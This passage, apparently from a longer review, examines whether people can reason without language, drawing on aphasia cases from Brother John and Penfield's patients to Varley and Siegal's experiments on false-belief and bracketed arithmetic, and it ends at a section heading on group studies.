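Brother John said that his inner speech failed along with his speech aloud. When he could not find a word for the examiner, he could not find it for himself either, though he could silently recite any prayer he could say aloud. He still maintained that he could think clearly. When shown a picture of a television set, for instance, he knew what it was and pointed to the one in the room, although he could not produce the word even in his head.

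He gave another example from a day when one of the researchers drove him to hospital. He knew that someone should have told the janitor he was leaving, but had difficulty putting this into words silently. This thought is more complex than recognising a television, because it concerns something that had not happened and what the janitor therefore did not know. But he reported only difficulty in finding the words, so some inner speech may have remained. He also said that he could work a tape recorder without silently naming the buttons or the steps, which is easier to believe of a practised skill than of a new problem.

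His account of listening describes a state closer to the worst phase. He heard people talking and knew it meant something, but could not understand it however hard he tried. Sometimes he managed to repeat a word to himself, which could help.

He was unaware of most of his particular errors as he made them, a form of anosognosia, or unawareness of one's own deficit. Yet he insisted that he always knew something was badly wrong with his language, and his behaviour during spells supports him. He kept a small radio within reach and turned it on to check whether he could understand speech again. He also went to his office and looked at the mail to see whether he could work. A patient who talks nonsense without correcting it may therefore still know that he is not making himself understood.

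The long spells made him increasingly dejected, and sometimes he wept bitterly over his isolation, even though he knew it would end. He thought sadness was an appropriate reaction to being unable to communicate. He did not think his tears were due to damage to both sides of the brain, which can cause crying out of proportion to what a person feels. Lecours and Joanette, who had seldom put much trust in patients' introspection about aphasia, began to keep his comments in mind when they dealt with other severely aphasic patients.

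### Whether he was really conscious

His reports would mean little if he had been only half conscious during the spells and had filled in the rest afterwards. Neurologists still find it hard to judge how conscious a person is when that person cannot understand questions. The International League Against Epilepsy now counts consciousness in a focal seizure as preserved if the person can respond appropriately during it and remember it later. Beniczky, Trinka and colleagues (2025) set out this rule in the position paper *Updated classification of epileptic seizures*, and warn that a patient who has lost comprehension may seem unresponsive for that reason alone.

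They give the example of a woman of 25 who hears people talking during her seizures and realises afterwards that she could not tell what they were saying. Her case sounds much like Brother John's, except that she does not respond to touch either, so they classify her consciousness as impaired. Brother John answered gestures with gestures and acted on his own initiative for hours.

Even specialists often cannot tell the two conditions apart. In *If seizures left speechless* (2020), Ferri, Vignatelli and colleagues had speech therapists study videos of seizures in 20 patients who seemed to lose language. The therapists could not decide in eight cases, partly because the seizures were short and the testing was poor. The researchers therefore recommend asking a patient who fails a spoken command to imitate a movement, and later testing what the patient remembers. Brother John did well on both,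 although the formal tests of imitation came after the peak.

*Aphasic Status Epilepticus Treated in the Emergency Room* (Inatomi, Nakajima and Yonehara, 2025) describes a man of 61 who could say only that he could not hear and that he was hearing noise. He followed no spoken or written commands but imitated several of the examiner's poses. Five days later he remembered realising, while watching television, that he could not understand a word of it. He also remembered knowing that he had been taken to hospital. The seizure had also made him deaf, so his case isolates the loss of language less well than Brother John's.

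The other patient, a woman of 80, arrived with severe aphasia after a convulsion. She too imitated poses that day, but later remembered nothing of it. The next morning she still could not understand speech or name things, but she ate with chopsticks and dressed herself. After she recovered, she could describe that second day's examinations, which is good evidence that she was conscious during them. She may also have been conscious on the first day and failed to store what she experienced, so her lack of memory does not show that she was unconscious then.

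Brother John's case is stronger than either of these because his spells recurred for years and the researchers saw for themselves that he was awake, active and severely aphasic during some of them. We still depend on his memory for what he felt and thought, but he reliably remembered what had happened during a spell, including conversations he could not follow and plans he had to abandon.

### How well he could reason

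The evidence that he reasoned normally is much weaker. Lecours and Joanette never gave him their routine tests of skilled movement and recognition when his aphasia was at its peak, which is when they would have been most informative. They also could not establish whether losing inner speech made him slower, less clear in his planning or more prone to error. Nobody timed him or counted his mistakes at the hotel, so that episode doesn't settle the question either.

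He was also unusually well prepared. He had had seizures for more than 25 years, including several hundred long ones if those had always been as frequent as they were when the researchers knew him. He had a bracelet, a written note and colleagues who knew what to do. A person who wakes up with global aphasia after a first stroke has no such preparation and does not know whether the aphasia will pass. Brother John's competence shows what a person can do without much language after long practice, which may be more than most patients can manage.

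His brain was not entirely healthy between spells either. His IQ was 113, but he scored in the lowest tenth for redrawing a complicated figure from memory. He also had abnormal results on several other tests, including one of working out the rule behind sets of figures. Lecours and Joanette considered these results consistent with brain damage. So if he had failed a reasoning test during a spell, researchers could not safely have blamed the aphasia without comparing that score with his score between spells.

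Long-term recovery complicates his case less than those of S.A. and P.R., because his brain had no time to reorganise during a spell of a few hours. But his brain may still have adapted over decades of seizures.

The doubt about Thomas Aquinas is reasonable, because in the hotel Brother John always had something in front of him to respond to, such as a desk, a gesture or a menu. To reflect on a treatise with his eyes closed, he would have had to keep abstract claims in mind and draw conclusions from them without such cues. Lecours and Joanette also did not know whether he could learn something new without words, and planned to find out.

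They could have learned a good deal by giving him Raven's matrices, the pattern-completion test, at the peak of a spell. This would have been a simpler experiment, but they don't report trying it. He would hardly have needed instructions, because he already knew the task. He had twice done better than about three quarters of people on it between spells, and those scores would have served as the comparison.

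## What other recovered patients remember, 1959 to 2026

Unlike Brother John, most people with aphasia lose their language only once, and only some of them recover well enough to describe it. Some remember thinking as clearly as ever, while others remember their minds going quiet. The losses lasted from a few seconds to many months, and accounts of the shortest ones are the easiest to check.

### Language blocked for seconds or minutes

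Surgeons who treat epilepsy by removing brain tissue need to spare the areas the patient uses for speech. Wilder Penfield, a neurosurgeon in Montreal, found these areas by applying a weak electric current to one spot after another on the surface of the brain. The patient was under local anaesthetic and stayed awake to name pictures during the test. In a speech area the current disrupts normal activity, so the patient may be unable to name the picture until the surgeon removes the electrode. Penfield and his colleague Lamar Roberts published their experience with the method in 1959, according to the textbook chapter *Electrical stimulation of the language areas* (2009). They drew on 273 operations on the side of the brain that handles language.

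Penfield described one patient in a 1967 lecture at Harvard, which the student newspaper, The Harvard Crimson, reported. The man recognised a picture of a butterfly but could not find the word. He tried to think of "moth" instead, failed again and snapped his fingers in frustration. Penfield said patients told him afterwards that they had recognised the objects perfectly and struggled only to find the words. He concluded that the brain stores a concept and its word in different places.

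The attempt at "moth" supports part of this. Moths look like butterflies, but the two words sound nothing alike, so the man must have known roughly what he was looking at. People in the operating room could also see him snapping his fingers, which fits his account. But the current had impaired very little. He still understood what he was supposed to do, and he could decide to try a different word. His case shows that a person can think of a butterfly without being able to find the word "butterfly", which is a much weaker claim than that a person can think without language. It also doesn't show where the brain stores the idea or the word.

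The Wada test, named after the neurologist Juhn Wada, removes much more. Before an operation, a physician injects a barbiturate into the artery that supplies one half of the brain. That half largely stops working for a few minutes, and the arm on the opposite side goes limp. If that half handles language, the patient usually stops speaking and may not understand instructions. Meanwhile, the examiner shows her several objects. After the drug wears off, he asks what she saw and then has her pick out those objects from a larger set.

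A patient who picks correctly must have perceived the objects and stored some memory of them while her language was largely out of action. Because she can answer by pointing, the result does not depend on how she later describes the experience. But remembering a spoon requires no reasoning. The drug also affects much of the hemisphere, not just its language areas, and can leave a patient drowsy or inattentive, so if she fails to recognise the spoon, we can't conclude that her loss of language was the cause.

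### A global aphasia that cleared within a month

A longer loss of language leaves time for more complicated thoughts. Patients awaiting brain surgery often take a full set of language tests, which hardly anyone does just before a stroke. Sierpowska, León-Cabrera and colleagues (2020), in *The black box of global aphasia*, describe a woman who developed global aphasia after surgeons removed a brain tumour. She recovered about a month later. Her language and other abilities were normal or nearly normal before the operation and three months after.

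The researchers gave her a simplified set of tests while she was aphasic. She had severe difficulty speaking, understanding and repeating, but correctly performed tasks that required her to analyse concepts or work without words. After she recovered, she told the researchers she had been able to formulate her thoughts internally throughout, although her attempts to say them came out wrong.

Her case is much better documented than Lordat's. Examiners established at the time how severe her aphasia was, and her test results agree with her later claim that she could think. But she is a poor example of thought without language, because Sierpowska and colleagues infer from her report that she still had inner speech and could process meaning. Scans showed that blood had collected outside the brain tissue and was affecting the middle frontal areas on the left, which would fit a temporary block on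 language better than its destruction.

Her meaning is also uncertain. In *The illuminating quiet*, a study of how people with aphasia describe their inner speech, Tichborne, Liu and Bose (2024) point out that the case report never quotes her directly. A person who says she had formulated a message in her head may have heard a sentence, or she may have known what she wanted to say without hearing it in words. If she did hear sentences, a patient can be diagnosed with global aphasia and still have inner language. An examiner who observes only what a patient says and how she responds can overestimate the loss.

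### Patients who remember thinking as before

Edwin Alexander, a philosopher in Toronto, had a stroke in 1980. In *Aphasia – The Worm's Eye View of a Philosophic Patient and the Medical Establishment* (1990), he claims that he had forgotten every detail of language but that his understanding of the world was unimpaired. In the ambulance he went over what he still had, beginning with being alive and conscious. He found the situation interesting, even exciting. He had a vivid idea of his wife but could not recall her name or his own.

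For two months he also had a particular Greek philosopher in mind but could not name him. Then he suddenly said "Socrates", although he still could not say the shorter name "Plato". He took experiences like this as proof that concepts exist without language and that a patient who recovers is reconstructing a language he already knows.

His aphasia was less complete than his main claim suggests. He says in a footnote that he could always understand some speech, even immediately after the stroke. He gives no test scores from the early weeks. He did take several standard tests, but complained that they asked only for the names of simple objects such as a knife or matches. He argued that anyone who understood the examiner's instruction must already have the concepts. This is a fair complaint about a test meant to measure language, but it also implies that he could follow the instruction.

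Alexander also believed that the lost words were "not dead but only numb" and that he constantly had them on the tip of his tongue. If so, he still had a language but could not reach most of it. His account supports the claim that people can think when they cannot find words, but not the stronger claim that they can think when no language remains. He wrote it roughly nine years after the stroke, and he had a reason to emphasise how much he had understood, because he was arguing against clinicians who, he thought, treated aphasic patients as stupid.

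Carol Schultz, who ran an outdoor activities shop with her family, had a stroke at 53 that left her with fluent aphasia. In her 2010 book, she recalls lying awake at night "thinking without words". She planned the work she would do when she got home and pictured herself adjusting the blades of a planer. Thinking without words puzzled her, and she compared it to the question of whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it.

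Tichborne and colleagues draw on her attempt to find the word "bird". She knew she wanted the name of the flying creatures, mouthed "bear" and realised this was wrong. She flapped her arms until a nurse supplied the word, which she repeated and almost immediately lost again. On another day she wanted the name of a road and could think only that it was connected with Jersey cows. She remembered a couple who kept them, then the colour brown, then the look and taste of cream, until the word "cow" suddenly came out. Her thoughts evidently followed an orderly sequence while she lacked most of the words for them.

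But her thoughts may have had some of the structure of language without its sound. Tichborne and colleagues favour this reading, partly because she describes looking for words for what she was already thinking. That is hardly decisive, because people also look for words to describe smells, which have no grammar.

Tom Broussard, a former naval engineer, also had fluent aphasia. When he could not write, he drew what he was thinking. In one drawing, the letters of the word "aphasia" run across the peaks of a mountain range. He made the drawing during the aphasia, so it cannot be a later invention, although his explanation of it could be. The letters show that he had not lost written language entirely. He also recalled that his thoughts in this period had the same "fractured grammar" as his speech, so he does not seem to have been thinking without language.

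### Patients who remember silence

Jill Bolte Taylor, a neuroanatomist, had a haemorrhage in the left side of her brain at 37. She had trouble speaking and, at first, some trouble understanding. The "dramatic silence" in her head struck her most. The voices that normally reminded her who she was and where she lived had stopped, and she wrote that her memories of the past and her dreams of the future went with them. She no longer felt like a separate solid object. She experienced this as bliss and later had mixed feelings about getting her inner voice back.

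Lauren Marks, an actor and doctoral student, had a stroke at 27. She remembers a similar state, which she calls "the Quiet". Without her inner monologue, she seldom thought about the past or future. At first she did not understand how ill she was, which spared her some distress. When her inner monologue returned, she also became anxious.

Tichborne and colleagues collected 338 metaphors related to inner speech from the books by Taylor, Marks, Schultz and Broussard. Taylor used metaphors of silence 19 times and Marks 26 times, while Schultz used them three times and Broussard never did. The researchers explain this difference by distinguishing two kinds of inner speech. Dialogic inner speech is talking things over with oneself, and phonological inner speech is holding the sound of a word in mind, as when silently repeating a telephone number.

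Marks lost both kinds, while Taylor lost only the first. On the third day after Taylor's stroke, a doctor gave her three items to remember. She repeated them in her head, ignoring everything else he said, and at the end of the visit recalled "firefighter", "apple" and part of an address. In their analysis, Schultz had the opposite pattern. She could carry on a train of thought but lost the sound of a word almost as soon as she heard it.

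This helps explain why the accounts seem to contradict each other, because people who say they lost their inner speech may not have lost the same thing. But the double dissociation rests on two memoirs, and the researchers did not test either author. It also requires counting Schultz's wordless thinking as inner speech. If we call it thought instead, she is a person who could still think when her inner speech had largely failed.

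Taylor's memoir contains one of the few detailed accounts of a failure to reason. When someone asked her who the president of the United States was, she repeated the key words to herself until she had found an image of a president and another of the United States, but she could not get from the two images to Bill Clinton. She gave up after hours of effort. Lack of language may have prevented her from combining the two ideas, but she may also have failed to retrieve this fact for other reasons, since the haemorrhage had affected her parietal lobe as well as her frontal and temporal lobes.

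The same doubt applies to the psychologist Alain Morin's interpretation of her experience. In *Self-awareness deficits following loss of inner speech* (2009), Morin argues that losing inner speech impaired Taylor's general self-awareness, as well as her sense of her own body, her individuality and her memories of her life. He had also drawn on *Recovery with Aphasia*, a 1972 memoir by C. Scott Moss, a psychologist who lost his inner speech after a stroke. Inner speech may well help people keep track of their lives, but damage to the parietal lobe, which contributes to the sense of one's own body, could explain why Taylor felt that her body had no edges. Brother John's inner speech failed too, but he still knew who he was and what he had to do.

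Tinna Geula Phillips, whose aphasia was more severe, remembers the silence very differently. She spoke six languages before a massive stroke in 1997, after which she was diagnosed with global aphasia. According to the magazine Nautilus, her inner monologue disappeared for several months, and she described the silence in a documentary as a total loss of identity. "I cried inside, because I cannot communicate," she told the magazine. She evidently kept enough sense of herself to suffer from what had happened.

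Phillips gave this account years later, after she had met her husband and had twin sons, and she still spoke in fragments. Nautilus reports her diagnosis but no test scores. Some claims about her silence, such as that it left her unable to process her thoughts normally, are in the journalist's words, so it is hard to know how much she meant by losing her identity. Her husband points out that nobody else will ever quite appreciate what it was like.

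Ardila and Rubio-Bruno (2017) review reports like these along with studies of patients' other abilities, and find that some people with aphasia have clear nonverbal deficits while others perform normally. They see language as the main instrument of cognition, and conclude that people without it interpret the world in a partly different way and develop new strategies for dealing with the world. This variation in nonverbal ability may also explain some of the conflicting memories, since a person who remembers a profound change in her thinking may have lost more than language. We could only know whether she had from tests done at the time.

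### Whether the memories are accurate

Recovered patients have to use their restored language to describe a time when they had little of it. Alexander's list in the ambulance reads like a series of sentences, but if he had really lost his words, he cannot have thought it in sentences. He may have had each thought distinctly, or he may have felt generally alert and only later divided that feeling into separate items. His memory of the unnamed philosopher raises the same problem, because once he had recovered the name "Socrates" he could no longer remember the idea without it.

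Taylor's book came out in 2006, at least five years after her stroke, so she had time to reinterpret her experience. As a neuroanatomist, she also already had a theory about what the left side of the brain does, and she used it to explain what had happened to her. Marks partly avoids this problem because she quotes from a journal she kept during her recovery. One ungrammatical entry already connects the return of language with thoughts full of "anxiety and fears". But she could write by then, so the journal can confirm how her inner voice returned, though not what the Quiet was like at its deepest.

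The patients in the operating room and in the Wada test provide the best evidence against this objection. Penfield's patient snapped his fingers before he could tell anyone why, and a patient who points to a spoon does not have to describe it. Sierpowska and colleagues also tested their patient during the aphasia, and the results support at least the claim that she could handle concepts. Only her memory supports her claim that she had also formulated in her head the messages she wanted to convey.

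People can also be wrong about their inner speech while they are having it. *Inner speech in post-stroke motor aphasia* (Kljajevic, Gómez and colleagues, 2017) compared eight people with long-standing aphasia to 13 healthy adults. In one task, participants judged whether the names of pictured objects rhymed, which required them to produce the names silently. The aphasic group did poorly on the experiments, yet its members reported using various kinds of inner speech in daily life. They may have overestimated their abilities, or they may have been describing conversations with themselves, which a rhyming test hardly measures.

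In a study that Tichborne and colleagues discuss, people with aphasia distinguished three experiences they had when they could not say a particular word: having the whole word in their heads, having it on the tip of their tongue, and having only the idea. These answers were associated with damage in different parts of the brain, which would be surprising if people were guessing. This makes it more believable that Brother John and Schultz sometimes had an idea without its word, but it does not show how well anyone can reason for weeks in that condition.

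The aphasia was also partial, which is a harder problem. The butterfly patient had lost access to a word or two. Alexander understood some speech, Taylor could repeat words to herself, and Sierpowska's patient probably had inner speech. Phillips may have come closest to losing language altogether, but her loss is among the least well documented. A Wada patient can lose nearly all her language while an examiner watches, but only for minutes, and she loses much else at the same time. None of these cases combines a nearly total loss of language with a long period of observed thought.

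People who recover and write books are also probably not typical. Alexander, Taylor, Marks and Moss all had academic training, and two of them had studied the mind or brain professionally. Lantéri-Laura, writing in the same year as Alexander, called a detailed self-observation by someone with long-lasting aphasia extremely unusual. *The Subjective Perspective of Language Impairment in Aphasia* notes that such books have since become more common and their authors more varied. But a person must still recover enough language to produce one.

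Tichborne and colleagues then chose four of the twelve books they had collected because those four writers discussed inner speech or verbal thinking. This was reasonable for their purpose, but we cannot use their results to estimate how common silence is. One book they left out was by a man who heard hallucinated voices during the first phase of his global aphasia, so his mind was not silent. Sierpowska and colleagues wrote up their patient largely because she reported inner speech. This bias is weaker for surgical patients who undergo stimulation or the Wada test, because surgeons select them for their epilepsy and not for what they might say.

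Some patients remember nothing, like the woman of 80 who imitated her examiners' poses on the first day of her aphasia and later had no memory of it. We therefore hear only from people whose memory kept working. Partial memory loss could also distort their accounts, because if Taylor or Phillips had forgotten most of what she thought in those weeks, she might conclude that she had thought very little.

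Experience sampling depends less on memory because researchers interrupt people during ordinary life and ask what they were experiencing just before. Tichborne and colleagues cite a study that used this method successfully with people who had aphasia. But the participants first had to learn what the researchers counted as inner speech, and nobody could explain that to S.A. or P.R., who could not tell who killed whom in a sentence about a man and a lion.

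## Patients with severe aphasia who could still reason, 2000 to 2006

People like S.A. and P.R. cannot tell anyone what they are thinking, but they can point at pictures and do sums on paper. In 2000, Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal of the University of Sheffield began publishing experiments that relied on these abilities. Several theorists had claimed that particular kinds of thinking depend on grammar, so Varley and Siegal gave tasks requiring those kinds of thinking to people who had lost nearly all their grammar. Varley (2007), in *Plasticity in high-order cognition*, argues that working out what language contributes to intelligence requires considering people who think well despite profound aphasia.

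These tasks test the theories more directly than Brother John's search for a hotel did. Finding a hotel takes many abilities at once, and no theory tied it to a particular kind of sentence. Theorists had said which constructions a person should need for the new tasks, so the researchers could check whether a patient still understood those constructions.

### S.A. and the language he had left

S.A. was a retired police officer who lost his language through an infection. Ivanova and colleagues report that pus collected in the deep groove above his left temporal lobe, and the accompanying meningitis led to a stroke in the territory of the left middle cerebral artery, which supplies most of the language areas. He lost tissue in the lower frontal lobe, the upper temporal lobe and the lower parietal lobe.

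He still recognised most of the spoken words in a picture-matching test but could only guess at reversible sentences. Varley, Klessinger and colleagues reported in *Agrammatic but numerate* (2005) that he could still write some noun phrases but never combined phrases into a clause. In their first study of him (*Current Biology*, 2000), Varley and Siegal reported that he also failed to identify the meanings of verbs.

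Varley and Siegal stressed that S.A. was unusual. Most agrammatic patients can still understand and build simple statements, which might be enough to support their thinking. S.A. showed no sign that he could put a statement together in speech or writing. In Jackson's terms he could no longer propositionise, so Jackson would have expected him to struggle with any thought that requires stating something to oneself.

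### Causes and stories

Varley and Siegal first tested whether S.A. could work out why something had happened. They showed him a picture of an event, such as a car that had crashed into a tree, and he had to point to its likely cause among three other pictures. For the crash, the choices were an alcoholic drink, a helicopter and an axe. An axe is used on trees and a helicopter is a vehicle like the car, so a patient who just chose something related to the picture would often be wrong. The word "Why?" appeared on three practice cards, and then he did 15 items without further instructions.

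They also gave him the picture arrangement test from the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, in which the patient rearranges jumbled drawings into a sensible story, such as the stages of building a house. The philosopher Fred Adams (2020), in *Global aphasia and the language of thought*, reports that S.A. scored in the normal range on causal reasoning and reached the 84th percentile on picture arrangement, meaning he did better than about 84% of the sample used to standardise the test.

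The second result is especially useful because it uses published norms, which come from far more people than a researcher could recruit for comparison with one patient. It doesn't show that he reasoned as well as before his illness, since he may have been even better then. Not every aphasic patient does so well. Baldo and colleagues mention an earlier study in which one of two patients was impaired on picture arrangement, although poor vision may have contributed.

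### Teaching a false-belief task without sentences

Psychologists commonly test theory of mind by checking whether someone can work out another person's false belief. For example, a child opens a pillbox, finds buttons inside, and is asked what a friend who has not looked inside will expect to find. The correct answer is pills, but many children under four say buttons.

English speakers usually report a belief by putting one clause inside another, as in "Tom thinks that the box contains pills." That sentence can be true even if the box contains no pills, so some psychologists suspected that people need this construction, called an embedded complement clause, to keep someone's belief separate from the facts.

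S.A. could not have understood such a sentence, so the researchers taught him the question another way, which Adams describes from Varley's later account. They gave him a bag of balls and, as he guessed how many it contained, showed him a card with a thought bubble and the word "think". He then counted the balls while they showed him another card with the word "really". He could learn what the cards meant from the difference between his guess and his count. After the training, the researchers could show him a pillbox full of buttons and ask what another person would think was inside, and what was really inside.

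S.A. made some mistakes but scored well above chance. A patient who always reports what he has just seen will get the "really" questions right and the "think" questions wrong, so the task detects that strategy. It is less good at detecting whether S.A. had learned to name a container's usual contents each time the thought bubble appeared, which would give the right answer about the pillbox without any thought about another person's mind. However, young children also know what pillboxes normally hold and often still get the question wrong, so this shortcut must be less obvious than it seems.

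The second patient, M.R., had lost much of the tissue around the left sylvian fissure, as well as deeper structures, to a stroke. He spoke in stock fragments and could only guess at reversible sentences. In one test item, a boy had caught something other than what he thought he had caught. The question about the boy's belief came with a card showing a thought bubble, and the question about what he had really caught came with a card showing a solid frame. M.R. got five out of five, which he would have had about a 3% chance of doing by guessing between two answers. Adams also puts him at the 64th percentile for causal reasoning and picture arrangement.

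*Mind over grammar*, a 2001 review by Siegal, Varley and Want, compares such patients with deaf children. Some aphasic adults reason about beliefs without explicit knowledge of grammar, while studies of deaf children suggest that knowing grammar is not sufficient for this reasoning. Together these findings resemble a double dissociation. But the adults had already learned to reason about beliefs and the children were still learning, so the comparison is less direct than one between two adult patients.

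The third case answered some of the doubts about the first two. Apperly and colleagues (2006), in *Intact first- and second-order false belief reasoning in a patient*, showed that their patient, PH, had severe difficulty with embedded complement clauses and with relative clauses such as "who killed the lion", the constructions most closely related to theory of mind in studies of children. PH still did almost perfectly on ordinary false-belief tasks.

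He did equally well on a new nonverbal test of second-order false belief, which is a false belief about what somebody else believes. For example, Mary watches John put his keys in a drawer and leave the room. She moves them to a shelf and does not notice him watching through the window. John knows they are on the shelf, but Mary thinks he believes they are still in the drawer. A person can't work out what Mary thinks John believes just by naming the usual contents of a container, so passing this test is stronger evidence that the patient was reasoning about minds.

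PH also passed a test of the different degrees of certainty that words for mental states imply, such as "know" and "guess", and knowing these differences might have helped him. Apperly and colleagues concluded that adults do not need grammar to structure their reasoning about beliefs, but they could not rule out that adults need the meanings of such words.

### Bracketed sums and embedded clauses

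Arithmetic offers a closer comparison with grammar because it has a written structure of its own. Some theorists had suggested that people translate mathematical expressions into a linguistic form to work out that structure. Varley and colleagues tested this with S.A., P.R. and a third man, S.O., a former university professor with advanced mathematical skills. All three had severe aphasia, and none could understand reversible sentences or build new clauses.

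To solve 36 ÷ (3 × 2), one must first work out 3 × 2 and then divide 36 by 6, which gives 6. Someone who ignores the brackets and works from left to right divides 36 by 3, multiplies by 2 and gets 24. The sentence "The man who killed the lion was angry" has a similar structure. The man was angry, even though the words "the lion was angry" appear together, because "who killed the lion" is a unit inside the larger sentence. Some of the sums had one bracketed unit inside another. In 50 − [(4 + 7) × 4], the inner brackets give 11, the outer brackets give 44, and the answer is 6. Working from left to right without the brackets gives 212.

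Subtraction and division also resemble reversible sentences, because the order of the numbers matters as the order of "man" and "lion" does. The researchers gave the men pairs such as 59 − 13 and 13 − 59, separated by other problems. A man who always subtracted the smaller number from the larger would get only half of these right.

All the problems used digits rather than number words. The men could write down intermediate steps but could not use a calculator. They scored as follows:

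| Task | Items | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 20 | 19 | 16 | 20 |
| Subtraction | 20 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Multiplication | 20 | 19 | 13 | 17 |
| Division | 20 | 19 | 11 | 16 |
| Subtraction with the numbers in either order | 40 | 40 | 35 | 37 |
| Division with the numbers in either order | 40 | 37 | 34 | 38 |
| Sums with brackets | 64 | 45 | 52 | 43 |

The scores in the last row are less impressive than the others, but only seven of the men's 52 wrong answers were the ones you get by ignoring the brackets. They mostly understood which part to work out first and made their mistakes elsewhere.

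Language also lets people extend a sentence indefinitely by applying the same rule again, as in "the man who is wearing a hat, which is red". To test something similar in arithmetic, the researchers asked each man to write a number between 1 and 2, then a bigger one that was still less than 2, and so on, using gestures to explain "bigger". In another such series, S.O. wrote 2.9, 2.99, 2.995, 2.997 and 2.999, then added more nines. S.A. got all 30 numbers right and S.O. got 29, but P.R. got only 19.

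S.A. also did not seem to calculate in spoken number words. When he heard a number between 20 and 100, he matched it to the right digits only 46% of the time, yet he got 19 out of 20 additions right. The evidence that he did not calculate in written number words is weaker, because he matched those to digits 96% of the time.

The men's injuries are also evidence about where the brain calculates. Scans of healthy people had linked multiplication to the left angular gyrus, an area of the parietal lobe near the language areas. S.A. and P.R. had extensive damage there and could still multiply. S.O.'s angular gyrus had survived, but he had the most trouble with multiplication.

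Varley and colleagues saw two explanations for their results. Arithmetic and language may have separate mechanisms for handling structure, or they may share one that the men could still use with digits but no longer with words. The results count against the theory that people must turn a sum into language to solve it, but they fit both explanations.

They also don't show that the men calculated as well as healthy people, because Varley and colleagues report no scores from a comparison group. A score of 45 out of 64 might be normal for a man of S.A.'s age and schooling, or it might be a clear decline. In *Recursive calculation abilities in agrammatic aphasia*, Bánréti and Mészáros gave similar tasks to a Hungarian engineer with Broca's aphasia and to one healthy teacher. The engineer got every ordinary addition and subtraction right but missed half of the problems that tested subtraction in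 both orders. In problems with brackets, he did the operations in the right order but often got the wrong answer. When he put in his own brackets, he placed them properly but got every total wrong. Like the other men, he could still handle the structure of the problems, but his arithmetic had clearly suffered.

### Comparing one patient with ten healthy people

It is hard to judge how abnormal a patient's score is when there are only a few healthy people to compare it with. Suppose ten healthy people average 80 points on a test, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread) of 8. The simplest method, counting how many standard deviations the patient falls below 80, treats 80 and 8 as the exact values for all healthy people, but ten people give only a rough estimate of them. *A taste for words and sounds*, a case study of a person with synaesthesia, warns that this method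 exaggerates how abnormal a patient is when there are fewer than 50 controls.

Crawford and Howell devised a test that allows for the uncertainty. *A statistical method for single sample analysis of HumanMethylation450 array data*, a genetics paper that borrows the test, gives the formula:

t = (x − m) / (s × √((n + 1) / n))

Here x is the patient's score, m and s are the healthy group's average and standard deviation, and n is the number of people in that group. With ten people, the square root is about 1.05, so the denominator is 8 × 1.05, or about 8.4. By the usual 5% standard, allowing for a difference in either direction, the patient's score must differ from the healthy average of 80 by at least 2.26 times the denominator, or about 19 points. He must therefore score below about 61 to count as significantly worse. If the researchers decide in advance to look only for a deficit, the cutoff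 rises to about 64.6.

A patient who scores 62 would therefore be "no different from controls" on the first version, even though, by the test's own estimate, only about three in a hundred healthy people would score that low. If he would have scored 95 before his stroke, the test has missed a loss of 33 points. "No different from controls" means only that researchers have not found a deficit, and with ten controls they could easily miss a large one.

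How much this matters depends on the claim. The claim that reasoning about beliefs is impossible without grammar can be tested by comparing S.A.'s performance with guessing, and he did far better than that. The claim that grammar improves such reasoning is much harder to refute, because it predicts only that S.A. would do somewhat worse than he would have with intact grammar. Ivanova and colleagues later tested him alongside healthy people of his age, but in 2000 only his picture arrangement score could show that he did as well as most people.

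### Leftover words, earlier grammar or another language

These patients still had some language. They recognised single words at rates far above chance, and they may have kept some inner speech, which Baldo and colleagues suggest helps people reason. This weakens any claim that they reasoned entirely without language, but knowing separate words does not enable a person to work out which part of a sum to do first or who believes what.

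Some grammar may have survived too, particularly in S.O. He correctly judged whether written sentences were grammatical in 35 of 40 cases, well above chance. On spoken reversible sentences, he chose the right picture only 32 times out of 100. Guessing would almost never produce a score that far below 50, so he may have extracted something from the sentences and applied it the wrong way round. S.A. and P.R. are better evidence that people can reason without grammar.

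Adams raises a related doubt about whether the patients understood their tasks without English, since the researchers often put their questions in English. Varley told him that getting a question across took a great deal of gesture, drawing and other informal help. Adams accepts that the patients would hardly have needed this help if they had understood English normally, but he worries that they may finally have grasped the task in some remnant of it. He compares them to a person with dyslexia, who misreads the order of words but can certainly see. But no amount of help enabled the patients to tell who killed whom in a simple sentence, so any English they had left must have been a poor tool for working out what people believe.

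They might also have depended on grammar they had learned long before, for instance when they first learned what brackets mean. Varley and colleagues accept this possibility and limit their conclusion to the adult mind. In *Math minus Grammar*, a news report on their study, Bower likewise notes that the results are unlikely to settle whether children use language to develop a sense of number.

Adams nonetheless draws the bold conclusion that the patients are evidence for the language of thought, a theory of the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Fodor held that people think in an innate mental code, separate from any spoken language, with its own symbols and rules for combining them. Among his reasons were that infants and animals think, and that a child learning a first language must already be able to form hypotheses about it. The code would also explain why anyone who can think that the man killed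 the lion can also think that the lion killed the man. If Fodor was right, a patient could lose English and still form both thoughts.

Adams finds signs of this in the bracketed sums and in older experiments. In 1973, Glass, Gazzaniga and Premack taught people with global aphasia to use paper shapes as words. The patients took about a month to learn the first ones, which meant "same" and "different", and most then learned one for "not". They learned to produce and understand three-word sentences such as "Andrea stir water" with about 80% accuracy, although none could understand a simple English sentence.

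These results fit Fodor's theory, but they also fit others. S.A. could reason without English grammar, but he might have used mental images or some other format unlike a language. The sums and the paper words also put the structure in front of the patient, much as Brother John always had a desk or a menu to respond to. It is also awkward for Adams that P.R. could not learn a rule for sound sequences in which some number of A's is followed by the same number of B's. Adams suggests that P.R.'s damaged hearing of language got in the way, and patients did somewhat better when researchers used shapes and colours instead.

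Adams also concedes that Varley and her colleagues tested fewer than ten people. That is enough for counterexamples, as he replies, but it doesn't tell us how common such patients are. *Keynote presentation* (2023), a talk on the whole series of experiments, claims in its abstract only that "some people with global aphasia" keep such abilities.

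## Group studies in which reasoning fails with language, 2005 to 2026

The single cases show that a few people reason well after losing nearly all their grammar. But in group studies since 2005, Juliana Baldo, Nina Dronkers and colleagues in northern California have given standard reasoning tests to many stroke patients, and those with aphasia have done worse on average than those without it. The patients who understand language least have usually done worst.

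Baldo and colleagues conclude that language helps adults reason, but they deny that reasoning requires it or that thought in general depends on it. They think it supports slow, effortful problem-solving, probably because people silently talk themselves through hard problems. Single cases like S.A. can hardly refute such a modest claim, but comparing group averages can test it, as long as the groups differ because of the aphasia and not because of something that comes with it.

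### Card sorting and two kinds of matrix

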